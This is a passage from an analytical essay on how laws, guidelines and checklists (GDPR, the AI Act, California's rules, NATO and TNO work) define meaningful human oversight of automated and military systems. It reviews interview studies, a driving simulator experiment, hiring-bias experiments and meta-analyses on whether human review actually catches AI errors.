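In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities ask for oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office adds in its guidance on AI that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation, but must weigh it up, interpret it and take additional factors into account. In 2025, the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on guidance that also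 covers the reviewer's working conditions, including time pressure and how the software presents its results.

The authorities began with a word that looks like a yes-or-no test, found that anyone could pass it, and added a principle. Black describes a drift from principles to rules, but here the first move was from a rule to a principle. The approach has since moved back towards rules, as organisations now have a list of considerations to work through.

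British law has moved further. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to the UK's version of the GDPR. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A minister may also make regulations describing cases in which involvement does or does not count as meaningful. Parliament adopted a principle and let the government turn parts of it into rules later, once cases have accumulated. Kaplow's argument about cost supports this order. The danger is that a minister could declare a weak form of review sufficient.

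The European Court of Justice took another approach in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated scores and left loan decisions to the bank. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Having a human at the bank did not rule this out, because the real decision might have come earlier. The same reasoning could apply to hiring software whose passing score determines which applicants a manager sees.

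The safeguards in Article 22, including the rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision, apply only to solely automated decisions. When an employer adds a person whose involvement counts as meaningful, the rejected applicant loses those particular rights. This is a reasonable exchange if the person is attentive, but not if they approve the automated result without scrutiny.

### California's three conditions

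California's privacy regulator has tried to define human involvement exactly. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in matters such as jobs, loans, housing and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to decide without human involvement. For human involvement, a reviewer must:

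- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. An earlier draft was wider and also covered technology that substantially helped a person decide.

The conditions look like a checklist, and a better one than most. The employer in the hiring scenario would fail it because nobody reviews applicants who score below the pass mark, though its manager may know what the scores mean and have the power to ignore them.

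Each condition nevertheless relies on a general principle. The regulations do not specify how long a reviewer must spend or how much thought counts as analysis. An employer could try to meet the conditions by sending the manager on a half-day course, confirming her authority in writing and having her open every rejected file for ten seconds. The incentive to do so is strong, because a business that meets the conditions falls outside the definition and need not notify applicants about the technology or offer them the opt-out and access rights that the regulations would otherwise require.

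### Box-ticking, evasion and mixed forms

The legal texts do not support the common view that rules invite box-ticking while principles invite evasion. Box-ticking means satisfying the items of a requirement without achieving its purpose.

| Text | Form | What it fixes | What it leaves to judgement | Obvious way to satisfy it emptily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Principle with fixed procedures | Who reviews certain weapons, and when | Which level of human judgement is appropriate | Officials sign without questioning the developer |
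| UN elements (2026) | Principles agreed by consensus | That compliance requires control and human judgement | Much of what that control looks like in practice | A state declares that its current practice is enough |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal | If-then rules with a strict default | The level of control in each listed case | Whether the conditions hold, and which exceptions to list | The operator has a veto and three seconds to use it |
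| AI Act, Article 14 | Principle with a list of capacities, and a two-person rule for one use | Which capacities overseers need | How much is appropriate and proportionate | A manual, a course and a stop button nobody dares to press |
| GDPR, Article 22, with guidance | Threshold that guidance turned into a principle | That significant decisions may not be solely automated, with exceptions | What makes involvement meaningful | A manager approves every output |
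| California's regulations | Definition with three conditions | What a reviewer must know, do and be allowed to do | What counts as analysis and relevant information | A trained manager opens each file for ten seconds |

The word "solely" in Article 22 is the closest thing to a bright-line rule in the table, and it left room for evasion because an employer can avoid the rule by adding a person to the decision. Article 14 opens with a principle, but a provider can reduce it to box-ticking by collecting a manual, a training certificate and a screenshot of the override. Braithwaite predicts evasion when large interests are at stake, and Black's account of firms that want a safe way to comply predicts box-ticking. The wording of the articles does not show how often organisations do either, which is an empirical question.

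Anyone who reads a rule closely can see its flaws in advance, though, so critics can point out before a ship goes to sea that a three-second veto is too short. With a principle, people may disagree for years about whether a system met it, and the first authoritative answer may come from a court after someone has died. But a court applying a principle can find that a three-second veto was never control, while an operator who followed a bad rule has a defence.

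Braithwaite prefers binding principles combined with non-binding rules, to try to keep the advantages of both. An organisation may depart from a rule if it serves the principle better in another way, but following the rules does not excuse defeating the principle. If this were applied to Article 14, a regulator might publish a minimum time per applicant as guidance. An employer with simpler files could justify a shorter time, but an employer that met the minimum while its managers approved everything unread would still be in breach. This arrangement needs a regulator with enough staff to investigate beyond the records, and it gives honest employers less certainty than a fixed number would.

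The other texts suggest different ways to combine rules and principles. Amoroso and Tamburrini put the principle into the test for exceptions, so that states consult it when they write the list and operators don't have to under fire. The directive and the two-person rule fix who must exercise judgement, which is useful where nobody can specify the right answer, provided that those people are free to refuse.

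Lawmakers could also specify what organisations must report. An employer might have to disclose how often its managers reversed the software's decisions, in both directions, and how long they spent on each file. Setting a minimum reversal rate would be a mistake, because good software should need few reversals. But an employer whose managers had reversed nothing in ten thousand cases would have to explain why. An employer could still avoid scrutiny by telling its managers to reverse three scores in every hundred at random, and a regulator would discover this only by reading the reversed cases.

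## Interviews and workshops: whether practitioners can use the requirements

A lawmaker who writes "appropriate" or "meaningful" into a text relies on the judgement of others, such as the engineer who designs the override, the officer who writes the operating procedure and the reviewer who approves both. If these people mean different things by control, the same principle will lead to different systems, and they will answer the same checklist question differently.

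A requirement is usable if people understand it, agree on how it applies and can work through it in the time they have. It preserves its moral aim if the systems that satisfy it leave somebody rightly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted both, since they set out to accommodate all the relevant moral considerations and also to guide policy-makers, engineers and designers. Interviews and workshops are good evidence about usability but much weaker evidence about the moral aim, because people can find a list clear and convenient even when it measures the wrong thing.

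### How the repertory grid technique works

Between March and May 2024, researchers from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO and two Australian institutions interviewed twelve experts about control over military systems. In *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) argue that the debate has stalled partly because the disciplines involved lack a common vocabulary. Human factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, may insist that an operator needs "situational awareness", but a software developer may not know how to act on that.

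Three of the twelve were philosophers, four were human factors specialists, four worked in engineering and AI, and one came from the military. Each had more than ten years of relevant experience, and all came from Australia or the Netherlands. The interviews lasted about two hours.

The researchers used the repertory grid technique, which George Kelly proposed in 1955 as part of a theory of personality. The interviewer names three items and asks which two are alike in a way that the third is not. In the practice round, which used animals, someone given a cat, a dog and an elephant might answer that the cat and the dog are suitable as pets and the elephant is not. The answer gives the interviewer a "construct", a scale with a name at each end. The interviewer offers more trios until the participant has no new constructs to add. Finally, the participant rates every item on every construct from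 1 to 5.

The grid keeps each expert's own words and still produces numbers. A questionnaire would have forced the researchers' terms on the experts, and twelve open conversations would have been hard to compare.

The eight systems in the real interviews were:

- an ordinary car;
- a Reaper drone, which two trained operators fly by remote control;
- a munition that circles for up to two hours in search of one radar signature, with no way to call it back;
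- a mini drone that looks for one person's face and kills that person, also without further control;
- a robot that takes written instructions through a large language model;
- a robot that behaves like a human team member, illustrated with a scene from a *Terminator* film;
- a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet, which spreads widely but acts only on one specific kind of machine;
- a program that spreads false stories on social media and learns to persuade better.

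Participants compared them "from a perspective of control in a socio-technical system", which means considering the people, the technology and the organisation together. The researchers added one construct of their own, ranging from morally permissible to morally wrong.

### A small shared vocabulary

The twelve experts produced 156 constructs and 1,248 ratings. Many constructs had similar meanings but different labels, so one researcher grouped them, another revised the groups, and they repeated this until they agreed. This produced 17 common constructs, which covered 111 of the 156 and were each mentioned by at least two experts. Another 26 were each mentioned by only one expert, such as whether an established military doctrine exists for the system. The researchers set the rest aside as unclear.

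To measure disagreement about a common construct, they took the spread of the ratings for each system and averaged it over the eight systems:

disagreement = (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) / 8

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the ratings that the first system received on that construct, and so on. A low figure means that the experts placed the systems at similar points on the scale. These are twelve of the seventeen:

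| Common construct | From | To | Times mentioned | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low | High | 16 | 1.3 |
| Destructiveness | Non-kinetic effects | Kinetic effects | 14 | 1.0 |
| Timing of control | Continuous | Set and forget | 12 | 0.7 |
| Embodiment | Virtual | Physical | 11 | 0.6 |
| Trust | Hard to develop | Easy to develop | 7 | 1.4 |
| Human involvement | In the loop | Out of the loop | 6 | 0.8 |
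| Situation awareness | Human needs much | Human needs little | 6 | 1.1 |
| Lethality | Non-lethal | Lethal | 4 | 0.5 |
| Moral sensitivity | Insensitive | Sensitive | 4 | 1.4 |
| Training | Little needed | Much needed | 3 | 1.4 |
| Team membership | Part of team | Not part of team | 3 | 2.1 |
| Abortability | Always | Very limited window | 2 | 0.6 |

Some counts exceed twelve because one person could mention the same construct in different words.

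The experts agreed most on properties that someone could nearly read off a specification, such as whether a weapon kills or whether its operator can still act after launch. They agreed least on team membership, trust, moral sensitivity and training. Most attempts to regulate these weapons start from the term "autonomy". The experts raised this construct most often, but its disagreement score was the fifth highest of the seventeen.

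The rows with two or three mentions deserve little weight, but the figure for team membership is still remarkable. Three ratings on a five-point scale can have a standard deviation of at most about 2.3, so an average standard deviation of 2.1 means the ratings were nearly as far apart as they could be. Perhaps some raters considered whether the machine belongs to the team and others whether its operator does.

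No construct came up in all twelve interviews. The researchers also compared the experts in pairs, dividing the number of constructs two experts shared by the number that either had used. A pair who used four and three constructs, with one in common, would score one sixth. The average over the 66 pairs was 0.18. No earlier grid study had used this measure, so there is no baseline for judging whether this is low for experts from several disciplines. The technique also lowers the figure, because interviewers ask experts for whatever differences occur to them, but not whether they would accept someone else's. Two experts with few constructs in common may therefore still agree with each other's lists.

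A checklist drawn from this vocabulary would have no item for tracing, because none of the seventeen constructs concerns who answers for the outcome. Situation awareness, training and abortability resemble parts of the property of ability and authority, and the predictability of the environment belongs in a moral ODD. Kwik (2022), who worked from policy documents and official statements, counted accountability among five core elements of MHC, along with awareness, weaponeering, context control and prediction. The interview question may explain the omission. Interviewees were asked how the systems differ, and someone who thinks that a commander always answers for her weapons would see no difference in accountability.

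### Similar control, different moral verdicts

The researchers then ran a principal component analysis, which condenses many ratings into a few dimensions that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first two dimensions captured 70 per cent of the variation. The anti-radar munition and the face-seeking drone lie close together on the resulting plot, as one would expect, because in both cases a person describes the target before launch and can do nothing afterwards.

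On the moral scale, however, the experts on average rated the drone the second most wrong of the eight systems, after the propaganda program. Some saw no fundamental difference between the drone and the munition, while others thought facial recognition so unreliable that using the drone would be highly immoral. They also disagreed about the two conversational robots. Some held that working with a robot as a teammate keeps people close to its decisions, while others feared that broad instructions would hide the immorality of what the robot then did. Most agreed about the propaganda program, which targets large numbers of citizens, and one participant objected that "you cannot mess with someone's brain!"

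Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince warn against using the grids to infer which constructs drive moral judgements, because eight systems are too few and a correlation would not show a cause. The comparison still creates a difficulty for a checklist of control features, because an item such as "the operator can abort the attack" has the same answer for the munition and the drone. Anyone who judges them differently must be relying on something else, such as how often the software is wrong, or that one weapon targets a machine and the other a person. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is based on the second difference.

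Participants also said they often lacked the context to make a well-founded moral judgement, such as how the developers had tested the algorithm and the exact conditions under which people would use it. A reviewer with only a form and a product description would lack the same context.

### The design map

To make the vocabulary useful to engineers, the researchers sorted it into three kinds of requirements. Functional requirements come from the problem or from what stakeholders want, engineers set design requirements through their own decisions, and derived requirements follow from those decisions. The researchers drew these as three layers, with lines showing dependencies. A covert mission, for example, must keep radio signals to a minimum, so secrecy affects how autonomous the system must be. Autonomy in turn affects how much awareness the operator needs, since a highly autonomous system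 does not require her involvement in real time.

The sorting involved judgement calls. The study found seventeen common constructs, but the layers contain fifteen requirements, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The eight systems varied widely on the design requirements. The researchers take this as a sign that designers have a lot of freedom, but admit that they partly expected it because they had asked for differences.

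The map seems usable. An engineer could see from it that choosing radio silence commits her to other choices, and could point this out to a customer who wants both secrecy and constant supervision. But the researchers do not report a trial in which engineers used it to design anything. They acknowledge that their grouping of terms may differ from what the participants meant. The twelve participants were chosen for their standing, so their views may be unusual in their fields, and only one came from the military. All twelve already knew the debate well, so a product team new to these ideas would probably agree less.

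It is more doubtful whether the map preserves the moral aim. It lays out options and their consequences but does not identify which combinations are acceptable. An operator may need less awareness to run a highly autonomous weapon, but a commander who will answer for the attack arguably needs more before she launches it, because she cannot correct anything later. A designer who relied on the map's link between autonomy and awareness could build a weapon that is easy to operate but that nobody understands well enough to answer for.

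### Moral decisions and team design patterns

The lead researcher on the grid study had already written, with three TNO colleagues, a guide to designing for MHC in the armed forces. In that guide, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) conclude that the design process "cannot be captured in a simple checklist". They also reject the waterfall method, in which engineers finish each phase before starting the next. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, van Diggelen nevertheless writes that the principle's effectiveness depends on more detailed standards, and calls the research a first step towards them. The two positions are compatible if the standards govern how people analyse, design and evaluate a system, and how often they repeat those steps.

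The definition in the TNO chapter is stricter than tracking and tracing. It requires that humans be able to make all the moral decisions and that machines make none, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition does not require. A moral decision is any decision that affects human values such as physical integrity, privacy or freedom. A machine may still carry out a decision that a person has already made. In the chapter's naval examples, a guided torpedo only carries out the decision of the crew that fired it. A mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature is less clear, as is an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues say there is no clearly definable boundary and that experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its orders.

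Two experts could honestly disagree about whether the mine satisfies the item "the machine makes no moral decisions", even though the item looks like a yes-or-no question. The chapter's summary rules out any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, while an earlier passage leaves tasks such as moving around to the machine. These two statements can conflict, because the route a rescue robot picks can determine which casualty it reaches first.

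Timing matters as much as the division of tasks. With prior control, people decide before the moral problem arises, so they have time to think but know less about the circumstances than with realtime control, when they may have only seconds. The chapter retells a US colonel's account of Taliban fighters shooting from the roof of an apartment building in Afghanistan. His soldiers did not know whether families were inside. They could call in artillery or an air strike, go in and aim at the fighters, or withdraw, and each choice shifted danger from one group to another. The legal principles of distinction and proportionality gave little guidance. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping realtime control for late adjustments.

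They use "team design patterns" to describe, at a high level, how a whole team of people and machines could share the work so that people keep control. For example, soldiers might mark in advance which buildings a robot may enter, and take over by remote control when it finds an injured person behind a barricade. Alternatively, the robot might wait for approval at every door. They applied some of their methods in a case study with military end users, who helped envision soldiers and robots working together on a search and rescue task.

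Patterns like these let soldiers criticise a design before anyone has built it, which a checklist at the end doesn't allow. But the patterns are drawings, so a box marked "human decides" looks the same whether the human has a minute or a second. The chapter addresses this in its text by requiring that people have enough time, information and awareness of the situation.

### NATO's seventeen methods

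A NATO research group reached a similar position in *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, published in December 2025. Its introduction sorts control by when people exercise it (in advance or in real time), by who exercises it (one person or several) and by whether it is direct or indirect. A checklist item such as "a human controls the system" could refer to any of the eight combinations.

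According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group found broad agreement that meaningful human control is necessary, but differing views on what it involves in practice. It identified 17 potential methods for ensuring control, including design guidelines, metrics for situational awareness and training for organisations. A "bowtie" model relates the methods to individuals, systems, organisations and society. The group stressed that no solution is universal.

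Unlike a checklist, where every item applies, a set of methods lets an organisation choose among them. This suits varied systems better, but it also lets the organisation choose the cheapest method. Training staff, for example, may cost less than redesigning a system to follow a guideline. Choosing well therefore requires a way to measure whether a method has worked, and the tools for this are still immature. The summary of a NATO symposium that discussed MHC in information warfare includes a call for researchers to "develop robust evaluation metrics for MHC". Metrics for situational awareness are not enough, because an operator can know exactly what a weapon is doing and still be unable to stop it.

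Adversaries make measurement harder still. The TNO chapter notes that enemies interfere with radio signals, which is one reason armed forces want autonomous systems. An abort function that works on a test range without interference may fail when an enemy jams the link. The chapter also describes opponents who exploit the other side's moral standards, for instance by using human shields or hiding weapons in hospitals. An opponent who knew that a person had to approve each attack could likewise try to present more targets than she could examine. These problems are not reasons to give up human control, but a checklist item about control would have to specify the conditions under which that control must work.

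Some defence researchers have moved away from the word "control". *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for a NATO symposium, says that how and why humans are involved varies between uses and types of system. The reasons it lists include performance, resilience, safety, legality and ethical commitments. Organisations will probably find "involvement" easier to use than "control" because it is easier to show. But the person at the fire button in Article 36's example is involved in every attack without having meaningful control.

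### Checklists for fairness and for trustworthy AI

Developers of civilian AI have more experience with checklists, although for related values such as fairness. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio, Luke Stark, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a fairness checklist. They were concerned from the start that people would misuse a checklist that did not reflect practitioners' needs.

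Madaio and colleagues found that work on fairness tended to depend on individuals who pushed for it without an established process behind them. Practitioners thought a checklist could formalise these improvised efforts and give the person who raises a concern something to point to. In the hiring scenario, an engineer who thinks the software penalises an accent could then ask for a delay as part of the normal process, without risking her own standing. The researchers also found that an organisation's culture affects whether a checklist works, so the same items might help in one company and become paperwork in another.

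The resulting checklist covers a product from conception to maintenance after launch. According to its introduction, working through the items does not guarantee fairness. The items are meant to prompt discussion, and teams can carry them out in different ways and to different degrees. The practitioners kept the checklist form because it fits into a schedule, but they dropped much of its yes-or-no character, so the result is hardly a checklist in the strict sense.

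The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group published in 2020 after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, comes closer to MHC because the first of its seven requirements is human agency and oversight. Organisations use it to assess themselves. It asks, for example, whether the people overseeing a system have had specific training and whether there is a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. These questions are easy to understand and answer, and they resemble the later list in Article 14. A yes about the stop button means little if nobody dares to press it, but a team that used the question to start a discussion might also ask when someone last pressed the button.

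### What a trial of the four properties would have to measure

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues did not test the four properties. A trial would need a comparison, because almost any structured exercise makes a team more careful for a while. Thirty engineering teams could each receive the hiring software with the same planted faults: the software marks applicants down for an accent, the manager sees only the applicants who passed, and the person named in the log never learned where the scores come from. Ten teams would work with the four properties, ten with the 2018 wording of tracking and tracing, and ten with only an instruction to keep the software under meaningful human control. All would have the same amount of time.

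Usability would show in whether teams finish and whether they reach the same verdicts. Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time. Suppose two reviewers each examine 100 systems and each pass 80. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on about 68. If they actually agree on 84, a standard correction known as Cohen's kappa gives

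κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

so they have achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance. Low agreement on a property would suggest that its wording leaves too much open, or that the reviewers needed more information about the setting.

To judge whether a team has met the moral aim, the researchers need measures that do not come from the list. If they counted a team as successful because it had produced a moral ODD and a log, the four properties would succeed by definition. For tracking, they could run the redesigned software on applicants whose circumstances no team had written down, such as someone who pauses because she is translating in her head, and have people who know the jobs judge the results. For tracing, they could ask the people named in each log to predict what the software will do with a new applicant. It is harder to find out whether these people accept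 that they must answer for a wrongful rejection, since most would say yes in an interview. It would be better to plant a fault that gives them a reason to halt the process and see what they do.

The teams that agree most might not be the ones that find the most faults. Teams might agree almost perfectly about the four properties and still miss the accent. The teams with tracking and tracing might find more of the faults but disagree so much about everything else that no regulator could rely on their assessments.

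Teams in a study also have little reason to cheat, unlike a company with a launch date. The researchers would therefore have to repeat the trial with something at stake, for instance by telling half of the teams that their product ships only if every item gets a yes. If those teams recorded more yeses and found fewer of the planted faults, the pressure to launch would be a more likely cause than the wording of the properties.

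## Controlled experiments: whether required human control changes outcomes

Researchers have planted faults in automated systems to see whether the people in charge would catch them. These experiments did not compare the four properties with another list, but they can show whether a feature that a checklist asks for, such as an override or an explanation, changes what happens. A reviewer can't learn this by confirming that a product has the feature. The researchers randomly assign people to get the feature, a different version of it, or none. If the groups then perform differently, the feature is the likely cause.

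### Two kinds of override in a driving simulator

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes an experiment at Delft whose questions come directly from the four properties. Twenty-four drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers, wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour on a two-lane rural road, and the drivers could only steer. They had to move repeatedly into the oncoming lane to pass slower traffic. On every automated trip, the software steered towards one motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected him, and would have hit him unless the driver intervened.

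Each person drove once without automation and then four times in each of two modes, in random order. In haptic shared control, the driver and the software turn the wheel at the same time and the driver feels the software's force. In traded control, only one of them steers at any moment. If the driver pushes the wheel with more than a small threshold force, she gets full control, and the software gradually takes over again one second after she stops pushing.

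A reviewer checking whether the driver could overrule the car would answer yes for both modes. But with shared control, drivers reacted faster to the fault, used less peak force, and kept a larger margin before a collision. They also took over more often, but this result is weaker evidence because the researchers counted takeovers differently in the two modes. Four other measures, including the smoothness of the trip, showed no difference. In exploratory comparisons, drivers also rated shared control higher for sufficient control, for understanding the car, and for working together with it. The experiment supports treating ability and authority as a matter of degree, since both overrides worked but differed in how well people could use them.

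The researchers also wanted to know whether measurements from the car could stand in for the driver's own sense of control. After each automated trip, the drivers rated several statements from 1 to 10. Five of the statements came from three of the properties. The researchers left out the moral ODD because it was the same in both modes. They had predicted fifteen links between these ratings and the measurements.

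| Statement | Property | Measurements expected to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | Ability and authority | Reaction time, strongest push, steering corrections, smoothness, time to collision | Only reaction time was linked, in the opposite direction |
| The car understood my intentions | Compatible representations | Steering conflict, takeovers | Link with steering conflict confirmed |
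| I understood the car | Compatible representations | Steering conflict, steering corrections | No link found |
| We were working together | Compatible representations | Steering conflict, strongest push, steering corrections, takeovers | No link found |
| I felt responsible | Explicit links | Takeovers, deviation from the software's path | No link found |

With fifteen tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce a little under one significant result on average. After correcting for this, the confirmed link remains significant but the reversed one does not. With only 24 drivers, the study could also have missed weaker links.

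The confirmed link is that drivers felt more understood when the software pushed against them less. But the car followed a recorded path with fixed settings and would have done the same for any driver. A manufacturer that used this rating as evidence of compatible representations could raise it by softening the steering, without making the car any more responsive to the driver's reasons.

In the reversed link, drivers who reacted later felt more in control. The researchers considered whether confident drivers had become complacent, but that does not fit the finding that drivers with shared control both reacted faster and gave higher ratings. They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger movement of the wheel, which feels more like control. If the link is real, a company that adjusted its cars to maximise drivers' sense of control could slow their reactions.

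Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes. The researchers had told all the drivers beforehand that they remained responsible, and conclude that this was enough for them to accept responsibility, even where the system may have impaired their ability to act on it. They connect this to earlier research finding that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. So one sentence in a briefing can give a driver the awareness that the fourth property requires, but that awareness is not evidence that she could have prevented a crash. The researchers also warn that a driver may feel in control when her real ability or authority is limited. They present their results as preliminary evidence for the method and do not generalise them to other drivers.

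### Recruiters and lenders who could ignore the AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on a much larger scale in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which represented doing a job. They also received a sum of money that tripled in value and decided how much to return to the lender, which represented repaying a loan.

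The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality, and was about 85 per cent accurate, against 91 or 92 per cent for the generic version.

Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in twelve pairs. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from the fair version and 477 from the generic one. All the professionals could choose whomever they liked, and they earned more if the applicants they chose performed better. Those with advice saw a grade for every characteristic of every applicant and knew whether their version took gender and nationality into account. The researchers told users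 of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

These overseers had much of what Article 14 requires, including a description of the system's main fault, an explanation of each output and the freedom to disregard it. Oversight still did not prevent discrimination. Professionals who decided without the system somewhat favoured women. Those who used the generic version favoured men and also discriminated against Italian applicants. With the fair version, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair version than the discriminatory one.

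They did not follow either version much. Even when two applicants' overall grades differed by two steps, they chose the one with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own summary, says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". This is consistent with the change in the group's decisions, because a weak influence that always pushes in the same direction adds up over thousands of choices. Checking how often a manager disagreed with the software would not have revealed the problem, and a reviewer might have taken so much disagreement as a sign of independent judgement.

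Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers overrode the fair version to favour applicants they preferred, and followed the generic version more when it agreed with them. Their analysis only partly supports this. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices, but by about the same amount whether they had the fair version, the generic version or no advice. The experiment had no condition in which the software decided alone, so it cannot show how much of the software's discrimination the professionals removed. It does show that the choice of software mattered. Deciding beforehand which characteristics the software may use, as a moral ODD would require, reduced gender discrimination more than telling people that they could disagree.

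Professionals followed biased advice more closely in a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, which the researchers had simulated to control the amount of bias. Participants' choices reflected the bias. Four of the five candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little besides the recommendations to separate them, which may explain why the advice influenced them more.

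### Automation bias and the power to override

People who follow a machine without checking it enough can make two kinds of error. They may act on a wrong recommendation, for example by rejecting a good applicant because of her score. Or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a driver doesn't look for a motorcyclist that the display doesn't show. The second kind is harder for a company to detect because it leaves no decision to question.

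The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people dismiss advice that would have helped them. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in a 2023 study, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In another study, AI assistance helped some radiologists and made others worse, and it was hard to predict which. Both tendencies can occur in the same office, so a warning to be careful about relying on the software is poor advice for someone who already ignores it.

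This is why a rule that a competent person may override the system is weak evidence that anyone will. To correct a wrong score, the manager has to look at the case, notice the error, trust her own judgement over the software's and act in time. If she succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time, she will correct only about 41 per cent of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A checklist item about overriding shows only that the organisation permits the last step.

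If the software is right 99 times in 100, a manager who accepts everything will look nearly as accurate as one who reads every file, and will finish much earlier. As software improves, managers therefore have less reason to check and less practice spotting errors, although the remaining errors may be just as serious.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without describing what the human does. They draw on a review by Green, who found that oversight policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. They advise asking what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. These questions would improve most oversight checklists, because a record of the manager's training and powers would not answer them.

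Human oversight sometimes works. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, mentions drivers who took over from automated cars in dangerous situations and child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. These examples don't show how many errors people missed.

### When giving a person the final say helps

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results as different as diagnostic accuracy and writing quality, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly

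g = (average of the combination − average of the comparison) / standard deviation

with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 conventionally counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The second comparison is demanding because it assumes that somebody knew beforehand which would do better. The losses occurred in decisions among fixed options (g = −0.27), which most oversight roles involve. For tasks that involved creating something, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not clearly different from zero.

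The result depended heavily on who was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues shows the pattern within a single design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
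| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who is worse at the task than the software corrects some errors and introduces others. In an invented example, the software scores 1,000 applicants and gets 50 wrong. A manager corrects 30 of those but also reverses 60 scores that were right, which raises the total to 80 errors. If her employer reported only the errors she caught, her oversight would look successful.

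In more than 95 per cent of the combinations in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The analysis shows what tends to happen when people have the final say, both when they are better than the machine at the task and when they are not. This supports the rule that authority should not exceed ability, and it counts against a checklist item that asks only for a human with the final say. The rule, though, concerns whether a person can do the task, not whether she does it better than a machine. An organisation may also accept some loss of accuracy because it believes a person should decide who gets a job.

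Later work has mostly confirmed the main finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that newer systems or better designs had solved the problem. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI and an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes compared the combination with the better of the two alone, and in those the combination again did worse (g = −0.35).

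AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Results also varied widely between experiments, so an average loss does not imply that a particular hospital or employer will get worse results by having a person check the software.

### What helps people catch errors

The driving experiment shows that the form of an override matters, but evidence about the other features of an oversight role is less direct. In *AI CHAOS!*, Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as supervision by someone who is "systematically prepared and empowered" to monitor a system and intervene, but say that well-defined methods for achieving this are still lacking.

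#### Explanations and feedback

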